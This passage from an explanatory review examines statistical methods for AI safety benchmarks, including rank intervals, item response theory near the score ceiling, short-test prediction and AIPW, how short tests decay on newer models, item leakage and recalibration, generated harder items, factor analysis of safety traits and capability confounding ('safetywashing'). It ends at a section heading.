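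With so many observations, a difference can be statistically reliable but too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting an *indifference margin*, such as two percentage points, and counting one model as better only if the evidence shows a difference larger than that. The rule also makes sense for safety leaderboards, but someone has to decide how many extra failures are unimportant, and that number surely depends on whether the failures involve insults or bioweapons.

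The bootstrap is a simpler way to get rank intervals. It redraws the items at random many times and records each model's rank each time. The word-sense study uses it for its leaderboard. In simulations for *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), Neuhof and Benjamini found that bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no models were tied but only 66% of the time when some were. Their method stayed at 98% or higher in both cases. Bootstrap rank intervals are therefore least reliable for deciding whether models are tied.

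### Does IRT separate models at the ceiling?

Spagliardi and colleagues argue that item response theory can distinguish models whose safety scores are all close to 1. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models score above 0.95, and their estimated abilities range from 1.19 to 6.06. They point out that models scoring 0.957 and 0.999 can differ by nearly five units of ability.

On a benchmark of 1,000 items, though, those scores correspond to about 43 failures and 1 failure. Equally safe models would almost never differ that much by chance, and a simple count of failures shows the difference. IRT mostly stretches the scale near the ceiling. It changes the order of the models very little, since ability and safety score correlate at 0.97 or higher.

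On a 1,000-item test, scores of 0.998 and 0.999 correspond to two failures and one, which is no evidence of a difference. Repeating the test could easily reverse the order. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from the same hosted models again, the marks changed on a median of 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items and 25% of TruthfulQA items. If one model fails a single item, another must fail at least seven items including that one, or eight others, for a paired comparison to be significant at the usual 5% level. The data can therefore separate 0.999 from 0.992, but not from 0.994.

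Estimating the model's ability, θ, doesn't add the missing evidence. Suppose every item has a discrimination of 1, and the model with one failure has an estimated ability of 6.06. The standard error is then about 0.35, and a second failure would lower the estimate by only about 0.12. At this estimate the 2PL predicts about seven failures, although the model had only one, because the prior pulls the estimate towards zero.

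The size of the five-unit gap is also hard to interpret. Spagliardi and colleagues call the units "standard units", but their prior assumes a standard normal distribution, in which only 12% of models would have an ability above 1.19. On Anthropic Red Team, at least 87% do, so one unit is not one standard deviation of the tested models.

The gap between two models' abilities determines the ratio of their odds of a safe response on a given item. For abilities of 6.06 and 1.19, the gap of 4.87 multiplies the odds by about 130 on an item with a discrimination of 1, and by about 11 on an item with a discrimination of 0.5. The ratio of the abilities doesn't show that the first model is five times as safe, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty would change that ratio from 5.1 to 1.8. In the example, the less safe model also had 43 times as many failures.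 None of these numbers measures how many times safer one model is in general, and none of them accounts for how harmful the failures were.

Harder items would help more than a different scoring method. Zhou and colleagues found that even the more demanding capability benchmarks contain many items with difficulties around 1.0, while the best models have abilities above 3.0. If two items both have a discrimination of 1, the one with a difficulty of 1.0 gives less than half as much information about a model with an ability of 3.0 as the one with a difficulty of 3.0.

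### The full benchmark as its own reference

θ may still order models near the ceiling slightly better than the safety score does, because it takes into account which items each model failed. Rank agreement can't show this, because Spagliardi and colleagues use the safety-score ranking as the reference. If θ corrected a mistake in that ranking, its measured agreement would fall. A fairer test would estimate both θ and the safety score from half of the items and check which better predicts failures on the other half.

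Evaluators who use rank agreement treat the full benchmark's ranking as correct, so a short test that reproduces its errors looks better than one that avoids them. If a judge scores harmful responses as safe on both tests, their rankings can still agree perfectly.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) shows how much a well-known benchmark's ranking can change when its scoring improves. The benchmark, SWE-Bench Verified, runs software tests to decide whether an AI agent has fixed a programming problem. With stricter tests, the new ranking of 30 agents had a correlation of only 0.79 with the original. An earlier attempt to strengthen the tests had given a correlation of 0.98, which could easily have made the original ranking seem sound.

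If a short test had a correlation of 0.90 with the original ranking, its correlation with the stricter ranking could be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.98. It would be about 0.71 if the two sets of errors were unrelated. Published agreement figures for short safety tests have the same weakness, and in their case nobody knows how well the full rankings would correlate with corrected ones.

Some of the agreement also arises because the short test's items are part of the full benchmark, and evaluators usually count the same responses in both scores. If all models were equally safe and every response were a coin toss, scores on a 20-item subset of SimpleSafetyTests would still correlate at about 0.45 with scores on all 100 items, and scores on a 63-item subset at about 0.79. The overlap matters much less when a short test uses a few items from a benchmark of thousands. In *How Reliable is Language Model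 Micro-Benchmarking?*, short tests chosen from one half of a large capability benchmark predicted the order of models on the other half almost as well as on the half they came from.

Comparing a short test with evidence from outside the benchmark would avoid the circularity. Zhou and colleagues did this for capability benchmarks and found that their selected items ranked models closer to human preferences. Preferences would be a poor standard for safety, since users may well prefer a model that complies with harmful requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that their short tests reproduce the full benchmarks but don't show that those benchmarks predict safety in deployment.

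### Is relative order enough?

Many decisions require only a comparison. A developer choosing between two training methods may need to know which resulting model is safer, but not the exact failure rate of either. An error that affects both models equally, such as a judge being too lenient by the same amount for each, doesn't change which one scores as safer. A short test can therefore be adequate for such decisions even if its score estimates are poor.

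The argument works well when the models' scores are far apart. On MMLU-Pro, ten well-chosen items were enough to order most pairs that differed by more than four percentage points. A new training method that cut harmful responses from 20% to 5% would probably show up on a short safety test too. But variants of one model tend to have similar scores, and so do the best models on a saturated benchmark. A rank agreement of 0.90 provides the least assurance for these comparisons. To compare two such candidates, the developer needs the paired difference between their scores, with an uncertainty interval.

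Choosing the best of many candidates adds another bias. If ten checkpoints are equally safe and each ability estimate has an independent standard error of 0.20, the highest estimate will on average be 0.31 above the true value, so the developer will think the chosen checkpoint is safer than it is. Retesting that checkpoint on items that weren't used to choose it removes most of this bias, and adds little work if the test is short.

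## Do short tests still work on models released later?

Evaluators build a short test from the responses of existing models and then use it on new ones. The agreement figures published for safety benchmarks come from an easier task. Spagliardi et al. and Fonseca Rivera et al. both split existing models at random into one group for building the short test and another for checking it, so the two groups closely resembled each other.

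Suppose a random split puts ten of 77 models in a test group and the rest in a calibration group, and four of the 77 are versions of the same model. If one of the four is in the test group, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of the others is in the calibration group. A test model scores above every calibration model only when the safest of the 77 is in the test group, which happens in 13% of splits.

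Researchers can make the test harder by splitting the models in other ways. They can split by family, leaving a whole group of related models, such as Llama or Qwen, out of the calibration. They can split by release date, calibrating on models from before a cutoff and testing on later ones, as evaluators do in practice. Or they can split by performance, calibrating on low-scoring models and testing on high-scoring ones, to imitate a stronger generation.

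### Predicting the full score by regression

Bowyer and colleagues treat designing a short test as an ordinary prediction problem. They look for a few items whose marks predict the full score, then fit a regression that estimates the full score from those marks.

The method chooses items one at a time. For each remaining item, it estimates how much a model's mark on that item reveals about the model's full score (relevance) and how much the mark overlaps with marks on items already chosen (redundancy). It then adds the item with the highest ratio of relevance to redundancy. For example, it would choose an item with a relevance of 0.25 and a redundancy of 0.10 (a ratio of 2.5) over one with a relevance of 0.30 and a redundancy of 0.20 (a ratio of 1.5).

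With x₁ to x_n for a model's marks on the n chosen items, the simplest version of the regression is

predicted score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_n x_n

*Ridge regression* chooses the weights that minimize the squared errors on earlier models plus a penalty, λ(w₁² + … + w_n²), which keeps the weights small. Without the penalty, results from 30 earlier models would not be enough to determine 100 weights. The best version also has weights for pairs of items, so passing both can count for more or less than the sum of their separate weights.

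Bowyer and colleagues tested this on seven capability benchmarks with results for 448 models. They used 30 models to build each short test, which contained 10% of the benchmark's items. On random splits, their regression had the smallest errors and a rank agreement of 0.95, compared with 0.89 for the average score on a random subset of items. The ranking advantage came from the choice of items, since a plain average of the same items ranked the models about as well.

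They then repeated the experiment with harder splits. The table shows root mean squared errors in percentage points, averaged over seven benchmarks, or six in the column for new families. GP-IRT is a tinyBenchmarks method that combines anchor points with predictions from item response theory, and AIPW corrects the estimate from a random sample.

| Method | Random split | New family | Top 30%, built on bottom 70% | Top 30%, built on bottom 50% |
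|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on selected items | 1.9 | 1.9 | 8.6 | 11.4 |
| GP-IRT | 2.4 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Anchor points | 4.9 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.7 |
| Average of random items | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| AIPW | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

Testing on a new model family made little difference, probably because most of its members scored within the range of the models used to build the test. On stronger models, the regression's error rose almost sixfold, and every method that selects items did worse than a plain average of random items.

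The regression's rankings also got worse. When it was built on the bottom half of the models, its rank agreement on the top 30% was only 0.65. The top models' scores are closer together, which tends to lower any rank correlation. But random items still reached 0.88, so the narrower range can't explain most of the regression's decline.

The likely cause is that the selected items suit the earlier models. Suppose those models score between 0.40 and 0.70, and about half of them pass each item on the short test. A new model that passes every item resembles the best earlier models, so the regression tends to predict a score not far above 0.70. But the model would give the same responses whether its true score was 0.75 or 0.95. Bowyer and colleagues therefore warn against using their short tests on models much better or worse than those used to build them.

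Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, had already found the same pattern with 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. Each method could use 50 items per new model. When they split the models at random, a ridge regression on randomly chosen items had an average error of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the plain average of random items. When they built the methods on the bottom half of the models and tested them on the top 30%, the regression's error rose to 13.6 points, while the plain average's error was 4.6.

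Using more items barely helped the regression. With 200 items its error was still 11.1 points, while the plain average's error had fallen to 2.0. For stronger models, random sampling with twice as many items beat every other method. Zhang and colleagues write that this also holds on random splits, but in their table several methods with 50 items had a lower error there than the 3.3 points for 100 random items.

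### How AIPW corrects a random sample

AIPW stands for augmented inverse propensity weighting. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from other areas of statistics, and it works as follows.

1. The evaluator draws n random items and runs the new model on them.
2. A ridge regression learns to predict the new model's mark on an item from earlier models' marks on the same item.
3. The regression predicts the new model's marks on all N items of the benchmark, including the sampled ones.
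4. The evaluator corrects the sample average with the formula below.

estimate = average mark on the sample + (1 − n/N) · (average prediction for the other items − average prediction for the sample)

Suppose a model passes 40 of 50 items drawn from a benchmark of 400. Its predicted pass rate averages 0.78 on the sampled items and 0.82 on the other 350, which suggests that the sample was slightly harder than the rest of the benchmark. To correct for this, we multiply the 0.04 difference by the unsampled share of the benchmark (350/400 = 0.875) and add the result to the observed pass rate of 0.80. The estimate for the full benchmark is therefore 0.80 + 0.875 × 0.04 = 0.835.

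AIPW stays more accurate on stronger models because it uses only the difference between two averages of predictions. If every prediction is too low by 0.10, the difference is unchanged. If earlier models' marks don't help predict the new model's, the predictions should be about the same for every item, so the estimate stays close to the sample average.

AIPW is only slightly more accurate than the plain average on stronger models. Zhang and colleagues found that with 50 items, AIPW did better on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but its error was 4.0 points compared with 4.6 for the plain average. With 200 items the two were nearly equal. Bowyer and colleagues report 95% intervals for the two methods that overlap. AIPW is a sensible default for someone who already has a response matrix, but a 50-item test that uses it is still much less accurate than the full benchmark.

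### Results in order of release date

Building a short test on the bottom half of models and then checking it on the top 30% is harsher than normal use, because an evaluator would usually include the best current models in the calibration. Splitting the models by release date is more realistic.

*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) selects whole benchmarks instead of individual test items and uses a model's scores on them to predict its scores on the rest. Smola's preferred rule, *facility location*, picks benchmarks so that each one left out correlates closely with one that was picked. On three collections of results split by date, five benchmarks chosen this way predicted later models' scores best on two and close to best on the third. A rule based on mutual information did worse on all three.

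These results show which selection rule works best on newer models, but they give little evidence of how fast any selection becomes outdated. Smola used one split per setting and lists the speed of decay as an open question. In another of Smola's experiments, which may matter more for safety, benchmarks chosen without considering a particular group of tasks predicted results on that group no better than randomly chosen ones. A short test built before evaluators worried about a type of harm may likewise predict that harm poorly.

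*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports more encouraging results. It covers eight benchmarks for agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools. Its short tests keep the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents solved. Ndzomga went through the agents in date order and chose the tasks for each new agent using the results of all earlier ones. Rank agreement averaged 0.95 over seven benchmarks. Leaving out one agent at a time, regardless of date, gave the same average.

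The result doesn't contradict the failures on stronger models. The short tests contained between 30% and 56% of each benchmark's tasks, whereas Bowyer and colleagues used 10%, so much more of the full score came from responses that the short test also counted. Ndzomga also updated the selection of tasks before testing each new agent, which isn't possible with a published fixed test. The evidence therefore supports using short tests only for ranking, and only if someone keeps them up to date.

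Ndzomga reports that score predictions got worse but rankings did not. The best method's R² (the share of score variance it explained) was 0.90 when leaving out one agent at a time, 0.71 in date order, and 0.54 on random 80/20 splits. The test agents in the random splits were not systematically newer, so time is probably not the only reason predictions got worse.

All these studies mainly concern capability. Safety benchmarks could behave differently because later models don't always score higher, as the drop between two versions of GPT-3.5 on AIR-Bench showed. A later model can therefore fall outside the calibrated range in either direction. A researcher could test this directly with HELM's published responses by calibrating on models released before a chosen date, building a short test, and comparing it with random items on the models released afterwards. Until then, the rank agreement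 of 0.90 from random splits is best read as optimistic for new models.

### Why short tests become outdated

A fixed short test becomes less precise when its items saturate, meaning that models pass nearly all of them. Suppose a test has 25 items, all with discrimination 2 and difficulty 0. The standard error is 0.20 for a model with an ability of 0, but 0.60 for a model with an ability of 2, because that model passes 98% of the items. Any model that passes all 25 gets an estimate of 1.68, whether its true ability is 2 or 5. An adaptive test can move on to harder items, but only if the item bank has them.

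A short test can become inaccurate when newer models no longer pass and fail the same items together as earlier models did. An anchor point may represent 120 items because earlier models that passed it usually passed the others. If a developer then trains a model to refuse one type of request in that group, the model may pass the anchor and still fail many of the other 119 items. The estimated safety score would be too high even if nobody trained on the anchor itself.

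Zhang and colleagues found that nearly every method, except the plain average of random items, tended to have larger errors on models less similar to the earlier ones. They measured similarity by how often two models both passed or both failed an item, beyond what their scores would produce by chance. If two models each score 0.80, chance alone gives them the same mark on 68% of items. An actual agreement of 84% is halfway from there to perfect agreement, so their similarity is 0.5. The correlations between similarity and error were often modest, so similarity explains only part of the error.

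Published short tests, such as those of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, may enter training data. Training on leaked items raises a model's score more on a short test than on a full benchmark because each item counts for more. If training on a leaked 25-item test turns five failures into passes, the model's score on that test rises by 0.20, but its score on a 400-item benchmark containing those items rises by only 0.0125.

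### Remedies from human testing

Organizations that run adaptive tests for people often limit the share of test-takers who see any one item. With 25 items per test and a limit of 20%, the item bank needs at least 25/0.20 = 125 items. The selection program enforces the limit by sometimes skipping an often-selected item and giving the next best one.

Exposure limits work less well for AI models than for people. A person sees one test, but a developer that logs the requests to its models could collect the prompts from every test. If each test draws 20% of the item bank independently, a developer would see about 89% of the items after ten tests. Exposure limits only slow the leak, so they are useful mainly with a large bank and a supply of new items.

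*Recalibration* means estimating the item parameters again from newer models' responses. The evaluator then has to link the new scale to the old one through anchor items. A simple method uses the means and standard deviations (SD) of the anchors' difficulties:

A = SD of old difficulties / SD of new difficulties

B = mean of old difficulties − A · (mean of new difficulties)

An ability θ on the new scale is then Aθ + B on the old one. Difficulties convert in the same way, while discriminations are divided by A. In the earlier example of the email item, the newer models had an average ability one unit higher than the old group and half the spread, so A = 0.5 and B = 1. The item's new difficulty of −2 and discrimination of 1 convert back to 0 and 2. A model's new ability of 1 converts to 1.5.

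Linking fails if the anchors have leaked, because newer models then pass them more often and the anchors' new difficulties come out too low. If their mean is too low by 0.4 in this example, B is too high by 0.2, and every newer model appears 0.2 units safer than it is. Evaluators should keep anchor items private and drop any whose difficulty has shifted much more than the others'.

The main obstacle to recalibration is the small number of new models. Organizations that test many people can calibrate new items by adding a few unscored trial items to each person's test. If each AI model answered five of 50 trial items, collecting 100 responses to every item would take 1,000 models. Running full benchmarks on fewer new models is more realistic.

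Ndzomga proposes a maintenance rule based on such runs. The benchmark's operator keeps the selected tasks fixed, runs the full benchmark occasionally, and selects new tasks if rank agreement falls below 0.75. The operator also runs the full benchmark after a sudden jump in capability, which can make the selected tasks too easy. The threshold of 0.75 seems too low for safety testing, because the safest of ten models could drop to sixth place while the others kept their order, and rank agreement would still be 0.82.

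### Generating harder items

Recalibration can't make easy test items harder, so evaluators also need new items. *Raising the Bar* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem with an older toxicity benchmark, on which successive GPT versions appeared less and less toxic. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced much more harmful output on newer datasets.

Generative Evolving Testing (GETA) writes new items during the test. GETA first trains a language model, Llama 3 8B in the paper's example, to write items of a requested difficulty, using a static set of items with known responses. It then repeats the following steps.

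1. Estimate each tested model's ability from its responses so far.
2. Generate several new items with a difficulty close to that ability.
3. Give the new items to all tested models and estimate the items' real parameters from the responses.
4. Use the items that came out close to the requested difficulty to update the ability estimate.
5. Collect the items that missed it by a wide margin, and train the generator further on them with their estimated parameters.

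The last step lets the generator learn to write items harder than any in the original set. GETA also checks each item's difficulty against real responses, whereas Truong and colleagues' question generator relied on difficulty predicted from the question's text. Jiang, Yi and colleagues report that GETA's results agreed better with models' behavior on unseen items than the results of earlier testing methods did.

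GETA can keep a test difficult, but it does not make the test shorter. With ten models, ten rounds and ten new items per model in each round, every model would answer 1,000 items, compared with 400 in the full HarmBench. Ten responses would also give a very imprecise estimate of a new item's difficulty.

Generated items also need human review. A request can be scored as harder because it is ambiguous or because the judge marks responses to it wrongly, and neither is evidence of a model's limits. A new item helps a safety test only if the model should still refuse it.

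### A random control sample

Evaluators can check whether a short test works on a new model by also running the model on a random sample from the full benchmark. They should draw a fresh sample for each model, so that one unlucky draw doesn't affect every comparison.

Let r be the number of control items, p the share that the model passes, and RMSE the short test's usual error on earlier models. The two results disagree by more than chance would normally explain if

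|predicted score − p| > 1.96 · √(RMSE² + (p(1 − p)/r) · (1 − r/N))

Suppose a short test predicts that a model will score 0.90 on a full 400-item benchmark, with an RMSE of 0.04, and the model passes 37 of 50 control items, or 0.74. The difference of 0.16 exceeds the threshold of 0.14, so the evaluator should not rely on the short test for this model.

A single control sample of 50 items would usually miss an error as small as 0.05. Averaging the differences over several new models makes the check more sensitive. With ten models and independent errors, the standard error of the average difference in this example would be about 0.02. An average overestimate of 0.05 would then be fairly strong evidence that the short test is out of date.

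The control sample reveals many cases in which the selected items no longer suit a new model or its developer has trained on them. It can't reveal a leak of the whole benchmark, since that would raise both results. The evaluator can also apply AIPW to the control responses to get a separate estimate of the full score. If this estimate clearly disagrees with the short test's, the evaluator should report the control estimate and run the full benchmark before using the short test again.

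## Do safety benchmarks measure one trait or several?

Most short tests try to reproduce one number per benchmark, and many estimate it from a single ability θ. One number is a good summary if models that are strict about some harmful requests tend to be strict about the rest. But if a model can be strict about weapons and lax about copyright, two models with the same score may behave quite differently, and a short test that reproduces the score won't show the difference. Researchers can check for separate traits by using existing responses to examine the correlations between items and between benchmarks.

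### Factor analysis

*Factor analysis* looks for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that would explain why test results correlate. Each benchmark has a *loading* λ on a factor, which is its correlation with that factor. If one factor explains everything that benchmarks i and j have in common, their correlation is

r_ij = λ_i · λ_j

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the abilities of 134 models separately on each of eight benchmarks, then analyzed the correlations between these estimates. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, correlates with them at −0.77 and −0.67. A single factor with loadings of 0.95 for HarmBench, 0.94 for SORRY-Bench and −0.75 for OR-Bench-Hard would give correlations of 0.89, −0.71 and −0.71, close to the observed values.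 One factor can therefore describe all three benchmarks, with OR-Bench-Hard loading in the opposite direction from the other two.

The factor that describes HarmBench can't also describe TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer. Those two benchmarks correlate at 0.52, so each would need a loading of about 0.72 on that factor, which would give each a correlation of about 0.68 with HarmBench, positive or negative. But the factor that TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer define has a correlation of only 0.01 with the HarmBench factor.

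A squared loading is the share of a benchmark's variance that a factor explains, so a loading of 0.95 means 90%. Across all eight benchmarks, one factor explains 47% of the variance between models, two explain 69% and three explain 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use three:

- *Refusal strictness*: HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end
- *Truthfulness*: TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer
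- *Contextual harm*: AdvBench and Health-ORSC

The 77% refers to variation across the eight benchmark abilities, but in their post about the study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe it as variation "across all the items". That is a much stronger claim, because most of the variation in single responses averages out within a benchmark.

### Two factors or three?

Adding a factor never lowers the variance explained, so the rise from 47% to 77% doesn't show how many factors there are. The third factor adds 8 percentage points, less than the 12.5% of the total variance that each benchmark accounts for.

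Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore use several other criteria. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better a factor model fits than a model with no correlations, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. It is 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three. The 0.97 is weaker evidence of good fit than it would otherwise be, because the three-factor model has 21 free parameters to fit only 28 correlations among the eight benchmarks. RMSEA, another common measure of fit, improves with every added factor but never reaches the level that researchers consider a close fit.

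*Parallel analysis* keeps only the factors that are stronger than those found in random data of the same size. One version keeps three factors and another keeps two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that the evidence for at least two is robust and use the third to describe further structure.

They are also cautious about the factors' names, which they chose by looking at which benchmarks loaded on each factor. The paper says the factors are not necessarily validated constructs, and in the post they say they "eyeballed" the names. This caution is justified, because Do-Not-Answer is a collection of harmful requests, and "truthfulness" is an odd label for what it shares with TruthfulQA. AHB and TruthfulQA also correlate at −0.56 although their factors are almost unrelated, so at least one of them must load on more than one factor.

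### Several traits in one IRT model

Factor analysis of benchmark abilities can't find separate traits within a benchmark, because it begins with one ability for each. *Multidimensional item response theory* (MIRT) works on the individual responses instead. With two traits, the probability of a pass is

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)

Here a₁ and a₂ measure how strongly the item depends on each trait, and a higher d makes the item easier. In an *exploratory* model, every item may depend on every trait, and the program estimates how strongly. In a *confirmatory* model, the researcher decides in advance which items belong to which trait.

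Suppose θ₁ is a model's tendency to refuse scams and θ₂ its tendency to withhold song lyrics. Half of a test's items ask for scam emails (a₁ = 2, a₂ = 0) and half ask for lyrics (a₁ = 0, a₂ = 2), all with d = 0. Model A has θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −1, and model B has θ₁ = −1 and θ₂ = 1. A passes 88% of the scam items and 12% of the lyrics items, B does the opposite, and both pass 50% overall. Fitting a single trait would give both models an ability of 0 and a predicted 50% chance of passing each item.

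Researchers can test whether the extra trait is real by hiding some responses, fitting the model to the rest and predicting the hidden ones. A trait that only describes chance patterns in the visible responses will not improve these predictions. The usual measure of error is *log-loss*, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the response that occurred. A lower log-loss means better predictions. In the example, the expected log-loss is 0.69 with one trait and 0.37 with two.

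Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran this kind of test on all eight benchmarks together, hiding every response from the held-out models. The table gives the log-loss per response, calculated from their published totals, and BIC, which also penalizes each parameter.

| Traits | Held-out log-loss | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.416 | 582,104 |
| 2 | 0.394 | 570,869 |
| 3 | 0.384 | 573,025 |
| 4 | 0.380 | 582,976 |

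BIC is lowest with two traits, but prediction is still improving slightly at four, the largest number tested. These results clearly rule out a single trait for the whole suite, but they don't establish three as the right number.

### Is HarmBench a test of one trait?

Stewart and colleagues looked for separate traits within HarmBench, using HELM's responses from 81 models to 398 items. They chose HarmBench because the other HELM datasets on refusing harmful requests are saturated, with average pass rates of 0.92 to 0.94. HarmBench's pass rate is 0.67 under their strict rule, which counts a response as safe only if both judges gave it the top grade.

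HarmBench divides its requests into three types. *Standard* items (199) are direct harmful requests, *contextual* items (99) put the request in a longer scenario, and *copyright* items (100) ask for protected text. Stewart and colleagues gave each type its own trait and compared this confirmatory model with single-trait models. They made five random splits, each hiding 20% of the responses, and fitted each model from 20 starting points per split.

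In the main results, the 2PL had a log-loss of 0.470 with one trait and 0.258 with three. For comparison, predicting a 67% chance of a pass for every response would give about 0.63. The improvement from 0.470 to 0.258 is weaker evidence for several traits than it seems, because the results for other response models show that most of it has a different cause.

| Response model | One trait | Three named traits | Improvement |
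|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 0.330 | 0.263 | 0.067 |
| 2PL | 0.470 | 0.258 | 0.212 |
| 3PL | 0.322 | 0.261 | 0.061 |

With one trait, the 2PL does much worse than the Rasch model, even on the visible responses. Its log-loss there, calculated from the published AIC values, was about 0.47, compared with 0.31 for the Rasch model. The Rasch model is a 2PL with equal discriminations, so the best-fitting 2PL must fit the visible responses at least as well. The fitting procedure or its priors must therefore have kept the program from finding it. Having too many parameters for too few AI models could make the 2PL predict hidden responses badly, but it could not explain the worse fit to the visible ones.

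The fair comparisons are therefore the Rasch and 3PL rows, where two extra traits improve log-loss by 0.06 to 0.07. This accounts for about 30% of the gap between 0.470 and 0.258, and the other 70% arises because the single-trait 2PL performs poorly. Stewart and colleagues use the 3PL as their main single-trait comparison. The three-trait model did better in all five splits and from every starting point, so the smaller improvement is well established for these AI models.

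It is less clear how many traits HarmBench measures. A seven-trait model based on topics such as cybercrime and misinformation reached 0.255, hardly different from 0.258. Exploratory models reached 0.287 with two traits and between 0.282 and 0.285 with three to ten. The peak at two may not mean that HarmBench measures two traits, because the ten-trait model also fitted the visible responses slightly worse than the two-trait model, which is another sign of fitting problems. Stewart and colleagues claim only that one trait is not enough.

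Separate traits help mainly because of the copyright items. In the three-trait model, the standard and contextual traits correlate at 0.785, while the copyright trait correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues attribute this to memorization, since whether a model reproduces a text depends largely on whether it learned that text in training. Without the copyright items, the single-trait 2PL worked much better, with a log-loss of 0.293, and separate traits for standard and contextual items lowered it only to 0.278. The two analyses aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that the copyright items account for roughly four fifths of the benefit of separate traits.

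### Did the other HarmBench study leave out copyright?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a single trait for HarmBench, and the model abilities they estimated agree closely with those from SORRY-Bench. This is probably because their version of HarmBench has no copyright items. Of its 296 items, 196 are standard. The other 100 seem to be either all contextual or all copyright items, since the original HarmBench has 100 of each.

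The counts alone aren't enough to tell which items are missing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't mention copyright items, and they use a language model as the judge for the whole benchmark, whereas HarmBench counts a copyright item as failed only if the protected text itself appears. Both facts make it more likely that the missing items are the copyright ones. Checking the item list in the released data would settle the question.

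If so, the two studies are compatible, because one trait describes the standard and contextual items fairly well, and a 2PL can work on those items even though it fails on the full benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used stronger priors and a different fitting method, which may have helped. They didn't report a test for separate traits within HarmBench, so their single trait is an assumption.

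If the HarmBench data included no copyright items, small models' inability to recite protected text can't explain why the 3PL, which has a floor, fitted the data better than the 2PL. Lenient judging would then be the more plausible explanation.

### How much of safety is general capability?

Some of the traits that safety benchmarks measure may have little to do with safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing*, before most of the psychometric studies. They define "safetywashing" as presenting ordinary capability improvements as safety progress, and they looked for benchmarks that make this easy.

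They first combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models. The score is the first *principal component*, the weighted sum of benchmark results that varies most across the models, and it captured 71% of the variance. They then calculated its Spearman correlation with each safety benchmark. The capability benchmarks correlate at 0.675 on average, so a safety benchmark with a correlation near that level ranks models much as another capability benchmark would.

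TruthfulQA scores correlate at 0.81 with the capability score, and scores on ETHICS, a test of moral judgment, correlate at 0.82. Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak on HarmBench has correlations between −0.28 and −0.43, so more capable models were somewhat easier to jailbreak. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlate strongly with capability, and add that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

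In *BenchMIRT* (2026), the nonprofit research institute Ai2 fitted an exploratory MIRT model to the responses of 100 open-weight models to more than 34,000 individual questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks test reasoning, and ten come from Ai2's own safety suite. The analysis did not use these categories, but it produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 identifies as general reasoning and safety. Ai2 found the same two dimensions when it repeated the analysis.

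The table shows how strongly benchmark scores correlate with these dimensions. The direction of a dimension is arbitrary, and Ai2's safety dimension runs from safe to unsafe, so the signs in the last column are reversed so that positive means safer.

| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| MATH | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| HarmBench | 0.32 | 0.90 |
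| WildJailbreak | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| ToxiGen (toxic language) | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP (dangerous knowledge) | −0.89 | −0.21 |

BBQ is one of the five benchmarks in HELM Safety, but its scores are almost unrelated to the safety dimension here. Its questions require a model to keep track of people in a short story and identify when the story doesn't contain the answer, so a low score may reflect poor reading comprehension rather than prejudice. Ren and colleagues found that scores on BBQ questions whose text supplies the answer correlated with capability at 0.77, while scores on ambiguous questions correlated at −0.37.

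WMDP scores tend to fall as reasoning scores rise, because models score higher on WMDP when they don't know dangerous facts. Ren and colleagues found nearly the same correlation for its biology questions, −0.88. Developers can't raise a model's WMDP score just by making it more capable, so the benchmark is poorly suited to safetywashing. But with a correlation that strong, a model's general capability already predicts most of its WMDP score, so the benchmark adds little information.

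HarmBench's standard and contextual questions both follow the safety dimension, while its copyright questions lean towards general reasoning. This is useful support for treating copyright separately because Ai2 used different AI models from Stewart and colleagues, although both studies used MIRT. WildJailbreak's 2,000 harmful prompts also follow the safety dimension, while its 250 harmless ones lean towards general reasoning.

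Ai2's "safety" dimension mostly measures whether models refuse harmful requests and resist jailbreaks, because most of its safety benchmarks test for that. Ai2 acknowledges that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. The choice of benchmarks probably explains why Ai2 found one safety dimension while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found two or three. Their suite had no reasoning benchmarks, so they couldn't check whether "truthfulness" is partly general capability, as the correlation of 0.81 for TruthfulQA suggests.

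These correlations may not show what a benchmark measures, because developers with the resources to train more capable models may also spend more on safety training. Capability and safety scores would then rise together even if the safety benchmark measured only safety. Correlations across finished models can't rule this out. A better test would be to train one model further on reasoning alone and see whether its safety scores change. For BBQ, the content of the questions makes the capability explanation believable without such a test.

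### What BenchMIRT adds to short tests

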